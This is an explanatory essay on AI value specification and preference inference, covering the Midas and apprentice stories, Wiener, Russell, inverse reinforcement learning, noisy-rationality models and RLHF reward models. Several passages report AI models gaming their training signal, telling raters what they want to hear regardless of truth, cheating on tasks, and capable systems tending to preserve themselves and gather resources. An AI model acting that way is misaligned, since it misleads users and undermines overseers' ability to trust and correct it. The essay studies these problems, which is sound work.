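# Inferring human values from behaviour, and the danger of optimising an approximation of them

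## The problem, and the stories of Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice

A machine that acts on people's behalf needs a representation of what those people want. Nobody can write down everything a person cares about, so designers work with an approximation. They write a scoring rule by hand or have a program estimate one from what people do, choose or say they prefer. The machine then optimises, which means it searches for the actions that produce the highest score. Research on inferring human values studies both how much behaviour reveals about what people value and what goes wrong when a capable machine optimises an estimate that is only nearly right.

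The better a machine is at optimising, the more any error in its objective matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Conn (2016) imagined a domestic robot that cooks its owner's cat after being asked for a tasty, high-protein dinner on a day when nobody has bought meat.

Four terms describe what happened. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, higher meaning better; the robot's adds up taste and protein. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, in this case what the robot cooks given what it finds in the house. The true reward is the reward function that would express what the household wants, cat included, assuming that such a function exists. The proxy reward is the approximate function that the robot has, and the one it optimises. With some invented numbers, the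 evening looks like this:

| Dinner | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lentils from the cupboard | 5 | 5 |
| Omelette, using eggs saved for a birthday cake | 7 | 1 |
| The cat | 9 | −1,000 |

A simple robot that can only use the cupboard cooks lentils. The proxy and the true reward agree on everything this robot can do, so the household would reasonably conclude that the reward function is fine. A better robot opens the fridge and makes the omelette. An even better one considers every source of protein in the building. All three robots have the same reward function. The error was there from the start, but the first robot was too limited to reveal it, so good behaviour from a weak system is weak evidence of how a strong one with the same objective will behave.

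Writers on AI usually explain this problem with two old stories, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. They often treat the stories as interchangeable, although Midas and the apprentice make different mistakes.

### Midas

Midas was a legendary king of Phrygia, in what is now Turkey. The best-known ancient account of him is in book 11 of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem from around 8 CE that Brookes More translated into English in 1922. Midas entertains Silenus, the elderly foster-father of the god Bacchus, for ten days and then brings him home. Bacchus offers Midas any reward he likes, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He tests this on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some wheat and an apple, and is delighted. But when his servants bring him a meal, the bread hardens in his hand, the meat turns to metal between his teeth, and the wine becomes liquid gold in his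 mouth.

Midas's wish left out the exceptions he took for granted. He wanted both gold and the ability to eat, but he had never had to say so because no ordinary way of getting rich had forced him to choose between them.

In Ovid, Midas can undo his mistake. He confesses, and Bacchus lets him wash the gift away at the source of the river Pactolus, whose sands have held gold ever since. Theoi's *Midas*, a collection of the ancient sources, dates the version attributed to Hyginus to the second century CE. In that version, Midas also goes hungry, pleads for release and bathes in the river. Neither version mentions a daughter, and nobody dies.

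Aristotle mentioned Midas's starvation much earlier, in a passing remark in *Politics*, written around 350 BCE. He asked how coin could be wealth if a man might have plenty of it and still "perish with hunger, like Midas in the fable". He did not say how the fable ended. He was distinguishing money from the things money is for. He argued that running a household takes only as much wealth as a good life needs, whereas people who trade for coin pile it up without limit because they have mistaken the means for the end, or, in modern terms, because they are optimising a proxy.

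The American writer Nathaniel Hawthorne gave Midas a daughter in *The Golden Touch*, a children's story copyrighted in 1851. He named her Marygold and described her as a little girl "whom nobody but myself ever heard of". She turns into a golden statue when her father kisses her, but Midas revives her with a pitcher of river water. The ending that circulates in discussions of AI is harsher than any of these versions. In AI and Faith's review of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the king turns his food, drink and family to gold and dies "in misery and starvation".

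Midas's wish is just as careless in Ovid as in the review, but in Ovid he is embarrassed for a week and in the review he dies. The outcomes differ because Ovid's god is still listening and is able and willing to cancel the gift. A faulty objective does lasting harm when nobody can withdraw it in time, a condition that the short version of the story obscures.

### The apprentice

The story of the sorcerer's apprentice is entirely about the second condition. Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century CE, tells it in *The Lover of Lies*. Eucrates travels with an Egyptian magician who can dress up a broom or a pestle, say a spell over it and have it fetch water and do the housework. Eucrates overhears the spell and, when the magician is out, sets a pestle to carrying water. It fills the jar and keeps going. Eucrates never heard the words that end the spell, so he splits the pestle with an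 axe, and then both halves carry water. Goethe turned the story into a ballad in 1797, with a broom and an apprentice who has forgotten the closing word. Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice and had every splinter of the broom grow into another broom. In all three versions, the magician returns and stops the enchantment at once.

The apprentice's request was largely reasonable. He wanted water, and for the first few trips the broom brought it. But he could not stop the broom, and when he tried to do so by force, he doubled the flow.

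Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, used the broom's task of filling a cauldron as the opening task in his talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). An earlier Stanford talk, which the institute published as *AI Alignment*, also used it. In an interview with Nautilus, *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”* (2018), Soares said that the broom neither rebels nor acquires a will of its own. It does its job "all too well", because flooding the workshop is a good way to be extra confident that the cauldron is full and will stay full.

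The arithmetic is short. Let the reward be 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. An agent that cannot be certain of the facts maximises its expected reward, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

expected reward = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

Suppose the water has reached the brim and the broom puts the probability that the cauldron is full at 0.99, because its eyesight might be bad or there might be a slow leak. Another bucket would raise the probability to 0.995. The reward function has no term for the floor, so spilling water on it doesn't lower the score. As long as any further action can raise the probability by any amount, that action scores better than stopping, so the broom has an open-ended reason to keep working at a job that sounds finite.

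Lucian's pestle differs from an optimiser in Soares's sense because it only repeats a procedure. It resembles the robot vacuum cleaner in Conn's article, which has no goal and smears a kitten's mess over the carpet because its designers' routine didn't allow for such messes. Locking the door to the well would stop the pestle, but an optimiser would try to get past the door if that slightly raised the probability of achieving its goal.

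His argument depends on its assumptions. If each bucket carried a small penalty, the broom would stop once that penalty outweighed the gain in probability from the next bucket. A broom built to stop at 99 per cent confidence would also stop, provided that it reached 99 per cent by harmless means. But the designer would then have to set penalties for harm to the floor, the carpets, the books and anyone asleep downstairs, and would be back to listing exceptions, like Midas.

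### From Wiener to Russell

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought these tales into the discussion of computers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that could beat the person who programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener took this as proof that machines can go beyond what their designers foresee. He worried mostly that people might understand what a fast machine is doing only long after it has done it.

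Wiener uses the apprentice to illustrate that point about speed. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Likewise, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's most serious example is a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but leads to the country's destruction.

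Wiener then turns to stories about wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener observes that magic in such tales grants wishes literally. He concludes that we must make very sure that the purpose we give a machine "is the purpose which we really desire", a moral AI researchers have quoted ever since.

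Wiener's full sentence begins with the condition that we are using a machine we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast or too irrevocably. Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), quote the half about purpose without this condition and put King Midas underneath, though Midas does not appear in Wiener's article. The condition implies a second remedy besides getting the objective right, which is to keep the ability to intervene, and the shortened quotation leaves that out.

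Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, had by then given the Midas problem its most cited technical form. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. He wrote that such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the surrounding argument. Russell worries about the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of the outcome, combined with a utility function that may not quite match human values. The worry has nothing to do with machines becoming conscious. He adds that a sufficiently capable system will try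 to stay in existence and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

In the dinner example, *n* is large because the variables include the eggs, the cat, the gas bill, the state of the kitchen and the neighbours' goodwill. The robot's objective contains only taste and protein, so *k* is 2. If a plan adds a little protein by making a variable outside the objective worse, the robot chooses that plan however great the harm. The word "often" in Russell's statement matters, because a missing variable that has no connection with taste or protein will probably stay where it was. A missing variable goes to an extreme when sacrificing it helps with something in the objective. Later work has proved a version of Russell's claim under explicit conditions.

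Russell called this the old story of the genie, the apprentice or Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". That description fits Midas very well and Soares's broom nearly as well. It fits Lucian's apprentice less well, because he only needed a way to stop what he had started.

### The standard model and three principles

Russell came to think that the fault lay in how his field defines its task. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls that definition the standard model: a machine counts as intelligent insofar as one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, people supply the objectives, and the machine does the rest. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function *R* and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then looks for the policy that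 maximises

E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states of the world and E stands for the expected value. Control theorists who minimise a cost and statisticians who minimise a loss work on the same pattern. Russell traces it to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted.

Specifying the objective works in chess because checkmate is the whole objective. Russell argues that outside such artificial settings, we are very unlikely to specify an objective so completely that increasingly capable machines pursuing it are bound to produce good results. He thinks the field applied a reasonable definition of human intelligence to machines without noticing that, while people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, machines ought to pursue ours, which are in our heads.

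*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles that Russell proposed as a replacement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. First, the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Second, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. It holds a probability distribution over many candidate reward functions instead of a single fixed one, a condition known as reward uncertainty. Third, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. Russell defines behaviour broadly, to include commands, requests, inaction, and even the objects and institutions that people have made.

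According to a 2020 Quanta Magazine profile of this research, the idea began on the Paris metro in 2014. Russell was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to choir practice when it struck him that the purpose of AI had to be something like the overall quality of human experience. That left open how a machine could know anything about that quality. Some months later he connected the question with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique he had proposed in 1998 for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

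The second principle would change little without the third. Russell concedes that if a machine can never learn more about the objective, its uncertainty averages out and leaves an ordinary problem with one fixed, average objective. In the egg example, suppose the robot gives equal odds to the eggs being free, which makes the omelette worth 7, and to their being reserved for the cake, which makes it worth 1. The omelette is then worth 4 on average and lentils are worth 5, so a robot that cannot ask makes lentils, as it would if it had been told that omelettes are worth 4. If it can ask, half the time it learns that the eggs are free and makes an omelette worth 7, and otherwise it makes lentils worth 5. The average is now 6, so asking is worth one point to the household, though a machine certain of its objective would have no reason to ask.

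Under the principles, a robot would treat Midas's wish as a clue rather than an order. Russell told Conn that what people ask for is evidence of what they want and "not ground truth". He would like the robot to ask Midas whether he is sure, whether he means to include his food, drink and relatives, and whether it might be better to turn only selected objects to gold by pointing at them and saying a magic word.

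In Hawthorne's version, the stranger who grants the golden touch does check first, but his questions are too general to help. He asks whether Midas is quite sure it will satisfy him and whether he will ever regret it. Midas sees no way it could fail, because he hasn't thought about what will happen to his food. Russell's imagined robot does better because it names the exceptions, but to do that it must already know a fair amount about what people would hate to lose.

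### Understanding a wish and acting on it

When *Human Compatible* was new, few machines had any such knowledge. In the notes to its podcast interview with Russell, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote that AI "lacks common sense" and simply does whatever people have asked. That does not describe current language models. Asked for a high-protein dinner in a house without meat, a model suggests lentils or eggs. Asked to assess Midas's wish, it points out the problem with food. The models learned these exceptions from an enormous quantity of human writing, so nobody had to list them. They still misunderstand people sometimes, but they are not much like a literal-minded genie, and the warning may therefore seem out of date.

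That would confuse understanding an intention with pursuing it. A system understands an intention if it can predict what a person meant, would accept and would object to. It pursues the intention if those predictions govern what it does. Confidence tricksters are often excellent at understanding their victims' intentions but don't pursue them.

Ovid already draws this distinction, and it undermines the usual moral of his story. Bacchus grants the wish "with grief" because he can see that Midas has chosen something harmful. He understands the king's interests better than the king does, so he is not being literal-minded when he acts on the king's words anyway.

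A trained system can understand what people want without acting on it, because the two abilities depend on different things. A language model gets most of its understanding of human intentions from learning to predict text. How it uses that understanding depends on which behaviour its later training reinforced. That training reinforces whatever earns a high score, whether the model did what people wanted or something that only looked like it. Language models no longer take users' requests as literally as a genie in a story would, but designers still face a very similar problem when they choose what to reward.

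If the score closely follows the designers' intentions, a model's understanding of what people meant helps it do what they meant and earn reward. Where the score and the intentions diverge, the model can use the same understanding to raise its score instead. For example, a model that can predict which answer a rater will like can give that answer whether or not it is true. Researchers have also caught models cheating on tasks in ways that the models could evidently recognise as contrary to what their users wanted.

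Soares's example of such a gap is the human brain. He told Nautilus that natural selection rewarded genomes for reproductive fitness but produced a creature whose hopes and fears often have nothing to do with fitness, as birth control shows. Humans are also the only species that has worked out what selection favours, and knowing it has not made them want it. The comparison establishes that a process can reward one thing and produce an agent that wants another, and that the agent can still want something else after it fully understands the difference. The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because nobody was checking the intermediate results of natural selection and changing the reward, as engineers do. Soares allows that engineers can design against the problem with a fair amount of extra work, though he largely expected methods based on rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad to fail.

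Algorithms that choose what people see on social media typically maximise clicks or something similar. Russell argues that they learn to change their users, since more predictable people are easier to get clicks from. Quanta Magazine describes how YouTube's recommendations, built to maximise viewing time, drifted towards more extreme material. It is hard to establish how far this has polarised the public, and Russell says only that it may be contributing. The software raised the measurable quantity that the companies picked, so the problem was not a misunderstanding. If a recommender with a far better model of its viewers' real interests were trained on the same quantity, it would use that model to keep them watching.

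The warning about wording therefore matters much less than it did. A user who phrases a request carelessly can usually rely on the model to fill in the exceptions, and a model with information about what people tend to forget can ask the specific question that Hawthorne's stranger did not. The warning about the training objective still applies, because that objective is still an approximation and a capable system is still optimising it. Wiener's condition, that we cannot effectively interfere with the machine once it has started, also still matters. The factory owner who finds out six months late is bankrupt even if the machine had enough information to predict that he could never sell the bottles.

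## How a machine infers preferences from what people do

Under Russell's third principle, human behaviour is the main evidence of what people want, but an action does not reveal the preference behind it. A woman who makes herself tea may like it better than coffee, or she may have run out of coffee. A machine watching her can infer her preference only if it assumes something about how people's choices follow from their preferences.

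Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, makes that assumption explicit and calculates with it. The machine needs a record of what a person did in each situation. It also needs a model of the environment, because inferring what someone wanted requires predicting what their actions would lead to. The other inputs are a set of candidate reward functions and a rule that gives the probability of each action under each candidate. The machine then compares the candidates by how well they account for the record. The estimate can be a single reward function or a probability distribution over many.

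Inferring a person's goal is harder than copying their behaviour, but it lets a robot adapt. A robot that has inferred a cook's goal can work out new movements when somebody rearranges the kitchen, instead of repeating memorised ones that no longer work. Writing the reward function by hand is also difficult. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

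### Assuming that people choose perfectly

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person under observation, whom the field calls the expert, behaves optimally. In their simplest case the machine knows the expert's whole policy. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts as usual, and Pₐ the same table for some other action *a*. The expert's policy is optimal for a list of rewards R, one per state, exactly when

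(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action *a*

Here I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The term (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the expert's expected total discounted reward from each state onwards. Multiplying it by P* − Pₐ gives the advantage of the expert's usual action over *a*. The inequality therefore means that the expert would not have done better in any state by switching to *a* once and then returning to the usual actions.

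Because R enters this condition linearly, linear programming can find solutions quickly, but there are far too many of them. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, since any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that made the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin. As The Gradient explains, they also preferred small rewards, with zeros in most states. These are sensible ways to break a tie, but nothing in the behaviour supports them, and the expert might actually care a little about many things.

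Assuming that people choose perfectly also means that a single slip can cancel any amount of evidence. Suppose the woman makes tea on three mornings and coffee on the fourth. If she never errs, choosing tea means she values it at least as much as coffee, and choosing coffee means she values it at least as much as tea. A reward function therefore fits only if it gives the two drinks equal value. Three hundred teas and one coffee would lead to the same conclusion.

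### Allowing for mistakes

Most later work assumes that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that grows exponentially with value. If a person can choose among several options, the probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / sum of exp(β × value of b) over all available options b

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes its two extremes. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the person always takes the best option, which brings back the assumption of perfect choice.

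Suppose a machine considers only two hypotheses about the tea drinker and assigns them equal probability at the start. Either she values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, or she values coffee at 1 and tea at 0. If she prefers tea, the rule with β = 1 gives a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 73%, that she makes it on any given morning. If she prefers coffee, the probability that she makes tea is about 27%.

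The machine updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. After one cup of tea, the first hypothesis has a probability of 73%. Each further tea multiplies the odds in its favour by e, about 2.7, and each coffee divides them by e. After three teas and one coffee in total, the odds are e², or 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

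Now repeat the calculation with other values of β:

| β | Chance that she makes the drink she prefers | Probability that she prefers tea, after three teas and one coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

The woman's behaviour is the same in every row, but the machine's conclusion ranges from complete ignorance to near certainty, depending on how rational it assumes she is. With β at 0.1, she would have to make tea twenty more times than coffee for the machine to be as confident as it is after four mornings with β at 1.

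The machine also cannot infer β from her choices alone, because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value. A careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can therefore behave identically. Researchers have to determine one of the two quantities separately, for instance by testing people on tasks where the experimenter already knows what each outcome is worth to them.

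*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a justification for the exponential form. Suppose someone chooses options that are, on average, within a certain distance of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the exponential rule has the maximum entropy, which means that it is as spread out as the description allows and assumes nothing further about the person. The wider the distance, the lower the β. The rule is therefore a reasonable default when nothing else is known about a person's mistakes, but not when they are known to follow a pattern. If the woman reaches for whichever jar is at the front, a machine using the rule will mistake her habit for a preference.

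### Long plans and taxi drivers

Making tea takes one decision. Most behaviour comes in longer sequences, where an action can be unpleasant in itself and still sensible because of what it leads to. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir therefore measured the value of an action by the reward that follows from taking it and then behaving optimally ever after. They put this value into the noisy choice rule and applied Bayes' rule to whole reward functions:

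P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability the machine assigned to the reward function R before observing any behaviour. Each later factor is the probability that a person with that reward function would take the observed action in the observed state. Multiplying them is valid only if the person follows the same policy throughout and is not experimenting, for example by ordering coffee to find out whether they like it.

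Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert is optimal and the machine knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours values near zero. The algorithm's preference for small rewards therefore amounts to an assumption about people's reward functions. They also pointed out that a probability distribution over rewards typically has several peaks, so the most probable reward function may poorly represent the rest of the distribution.

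Another of their theorems proves that a machine does best to optimise the average of the possible reward functions if it will learn nothing more, a point Russell concedes about uncertainty.

The Bayesian method takes a lot of computation because the machine has to work out how a person would have behaved under each candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir used a program that moves through the space of reward functions in small steps and reuses most of the previous plan at each one. They tested it on random artificial environments with between 10 and 1,000 states, using simulated agents that behaved well but imperfectly. The program's estimates came substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir could measure this because they had generated the rewards themselves, but a real person's reward function isn't available for comparison.

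For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of those counts and set out to find the weights.

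They required the model's routes to have the same average counts as the drivers' routes. Many distributions over routes meet that requirement, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond those the counts imply. In a road network, where a driver who turns left reliably ends up on the road to the left, the probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is the same noisy choice rule, applied to complete routes. The program fits the weights by repeated correction. If the model's routes contain more hard left turns than the drivers' routes, the program lowers the reward for a hard left turn and tries again, until the counts match.

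The predicted probabilities depend on whether the rule applies to whole routes or to single actions. Consider three equally good routes from A to B, one of which splits off at the first junction while the other two share a stretch before separating. Under Ramachandran and Amir's version, the driver has two equally good actions at the first junction, so the route that splits off there gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Under the maximum-entropy version, each route gets a third. If a driver in fact used all three equally often, the action-by-action model would wrongly imply a preference for the shared stretch.

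Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. Given a trip's start and destination, the route the model rated most likely shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The best action-by-action model managed 77.7%, and a model that assumed everyone takes the fastest route managed 72.4%. Most of the success therefore comes from knowing that taxi drivers want to arrive quickly, and the inferred preferences add about six points. The researchers had already discarded roughly 30% of the trips for being too short, too noisy or too circular, and the aims of a driver going in circles are hard to infer. The experiment measured how well the model predicts routes, but could not establish whether the drivers dislike left turns as much as the weights imply.

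A later variant, maximum causal entropy, works better when the outcomes of actions are partly random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of the problem at the time.

### Corrections, commands and the off switch

People reveal what they want when they carry out a task, but also when they compare options, give orders, push a robot's arm aside or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues showed that the noisy choice rule can interpret all of these behaviours if the designer specifies, for each one, which options the person was choosing from and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. They call any behaviour that fits this scheme a reward-rational choice.

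When a person compares two behaviours, those two are the options. In a demonstration, the options are all the things the person could have done. When someone pushes a robot arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given. Each push corresponds to the robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the position the arm was pushed to.

An owner who can switch a robot off chooses between letting it finish its plan and making it stay where it is. Suppose staying put is worth 0 to the owner, and the robot assigns equal probability to its plan being worth 2 or −2. With β at 1, the owner presses the off button 12% of the time if the plan is worth 2 and 88% of the time if it is worth −2. A press therefore raises the probability that the plan was bad from 50% to 88%. Besides stopping now, the robot can use this evidence about the owner's preferences in later decisions.

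Commands work similarly. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. By considering what else the speaker might have said, the robot can infer that it should carry on by a dry route. The state of a room is also evidence. If a carpet on the shortest way across has no footprints, people have presumably been walking around it on purpose.

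If the signals are independent given the reward function, the machine can multiply their probabilities to learn from all of them together. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative signal to request at first, when the machine knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for settling details.

The weak point of this method is that the machine usually has to guess which options the person had. If the tea drinker had no coffee in the house, she would have made tea whatever she preferred, so her choice is no evidence of her preference and the probability should stay at 50%. A machine that wrongly assumes she had coffee will raise the probability to 73% after one cup, and raise it further every morning that she has only tea. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would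 have written by hand.

### Reward models

The most widely used descendant of these methods is the reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains a system to score well on it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the approach to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing programs behaviours that people can recognise but not easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot whose body is unlike a human's. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. Each answer typically took three to five seconds, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as the backflip.

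The network gives each clip a score, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

This is the noisy choice rule with two options, and with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and a gap of 1 gives 73%, as in the tea example. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This widens the gap when the model has underrated the preferred clip, and narrows or reverses it when a person picks the clip with the lower score.

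The pure rule implies that people almost never make a mistake when one option is far better, but raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

Developers now apply the same method to language models, using comparisons of answers instead of video clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the canonical reward model as a Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that this approach is also often based on the Bradley–Terry assumption. More recently, the method in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a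 separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each user instead of pooling everyone's judgements, so that one person's preference for short answers and another's for long ones do not cancel out.

Maximum likelihood keeps only the reward function that best fits the data and drops the rest of the distribution. For three teas and one coffee, the best-fitting gap in reward is about 1.1, which predicts tea 75% of the time. Three hundred teas and one hundred coffees give the same gap, though that estimate rests on a hundred times as much evidence. A machine with only the gap cannot tell that four mornings are too few and that it should ask.

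This loss is easy to overlook because a reward model does produce probabilities. But a prediction that 75% of raters will prefer an answer describes how much raters vary, assuming the model's scores are right. The scores could be badly wrong and the prediction would be the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises developers to judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it was not trained on and by how systems trained on it behave, and not to read its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

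Developers can keep some of the uncertainty by training several reward models on different samples of the data and comparing their predictions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the differences between predictions to decide which clips to show people next. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. The system in training still optimised the average of the models' predictions, as if that average were the known objective.

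### Language models as a source of hypotheses

A full Bayesian calculation keeps the uncertainty, but somebody has to supply the candidate explanations, and everyday behaviour has no obvious list of them. Researchers have begun to use language models to propose goals that might explain what a person did, based on a description of it. The model can also estimate how likely the person would have been to act that way under each goal. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule to those estimates.

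For the tea drinker, a language model might generate a third hypothesis, that she has no preference and takes whichever jar is nearer, which gives each drink a probability of a half. If the machine starts with equal weight on all three hypotheses and keeps β at 1, then after the same three teas and one coffee the probabilities are 58% for a preference for tea, 34% for indifference and 8% for a preference for coffee. With only the first two hypotheses, the figure for tea was 88%, so adding the third lowered it without any change in her behaviour.

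When a language model estimates how likely an action is under each goal, its estimates replace β as the assumption about how rational people are. This assumption is harder to inspect. A designer who doubts that β is 1 can change it to 0.1 and see how the conclusion changes, but a language model's assumptions about how often people fail to do what they want are spread across billions of parameters.

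## Why behaviour does not settle what people value

More data would not remove the need for assumptions about how people choose. Even if a machine knew exactly what someone would do in every situation, several accounts of what she values would still fit her behaviour. Some of these accounts differ in ways that never affect what the machine should do for her, but others are exact opposites.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

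*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function don't change behaviour. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. A perfect optimiser who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 acts exactly like one who values them at 100 and 0.

Another such change, potential-based shaping, moves reward around in time. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state *s*, and replace the reward for taking action *a* in *s* and arriving in *s′* with

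R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a woman can walk to work directly or by way of a bakery, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the bakery and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the bakery then adds 9 to her reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 when she sets out. The two cancel, so the value of the bakery route doesn't change. Her behaviour therefore can't reveal whether she loves arriving at the bakery and hates leaving it, or is indifferent to both.

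Rescaling and shaping are harmless because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The zero reward also fits any optimal behaviour, but a machine that adopted it would have no basis for choosing between outcomes. Assuming noisy rationality rules out the zero reward for anyone who makes tea more often than coffee, because somebody who cared about nothing would make both equally often.

Perfect optimisers also reveal only their favourite option. If the woman always makes tea, a machine can't learn from her choices whether she prefers coffee to water, which it would need to know if the tea ran out. A noisily rational woman reveals more, because when she occasionally doesn't make tea, she would choose coffee more often than water if she preferred it.

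Uncertain outcomes cause more trouble. Say she takes a bus that is equally likely to go to the beach or the museum, and the machine works out that the trip is worth 1 to her on average. The beach could be worth 2 and the museum 0, or the beach 0 and the museum 2, or the beach −8 and the museum 10. As long as the odds stay the same, the machine can use any of these pairs and give good advice. If the bus starts going only to the beach, the trip is worth 2, 0 or −8, depending on which pair is correct.

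Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever the probabilities in a new environment differ from those in the old one, rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can give an action any value. This problem arises when a robot learns in a simulator and then works in a slightly different real building. The proof allows the reward to depend on both the action and its result, so reaching a beach by bus may be worth something different from reaching it by train. A designer who assumes that the beach is worth the same either way can learn about its value from other trips.

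### Values and mistakes

The bus and the bakery are ambiguous even when the machine knows how the woman turns her values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the machine knows this. They described a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

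If the woman makes tea every morning, at least four pairs fit:

| What she values | How she chooses | How a machine would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Tea above coffee | Takes the best option | Bring tea |
| Coffee above tea | Takes the worst option | Bring coffee |
| Nothing | Makes tea regardless | Do anything at all |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | Takes the best option | Leave her to it |

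Maximising a reward R is the same as minimising −R. A rational tea lover therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational coffee lover, who always picks what she values least, and observing them in more situations cannot tell them apart. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway.

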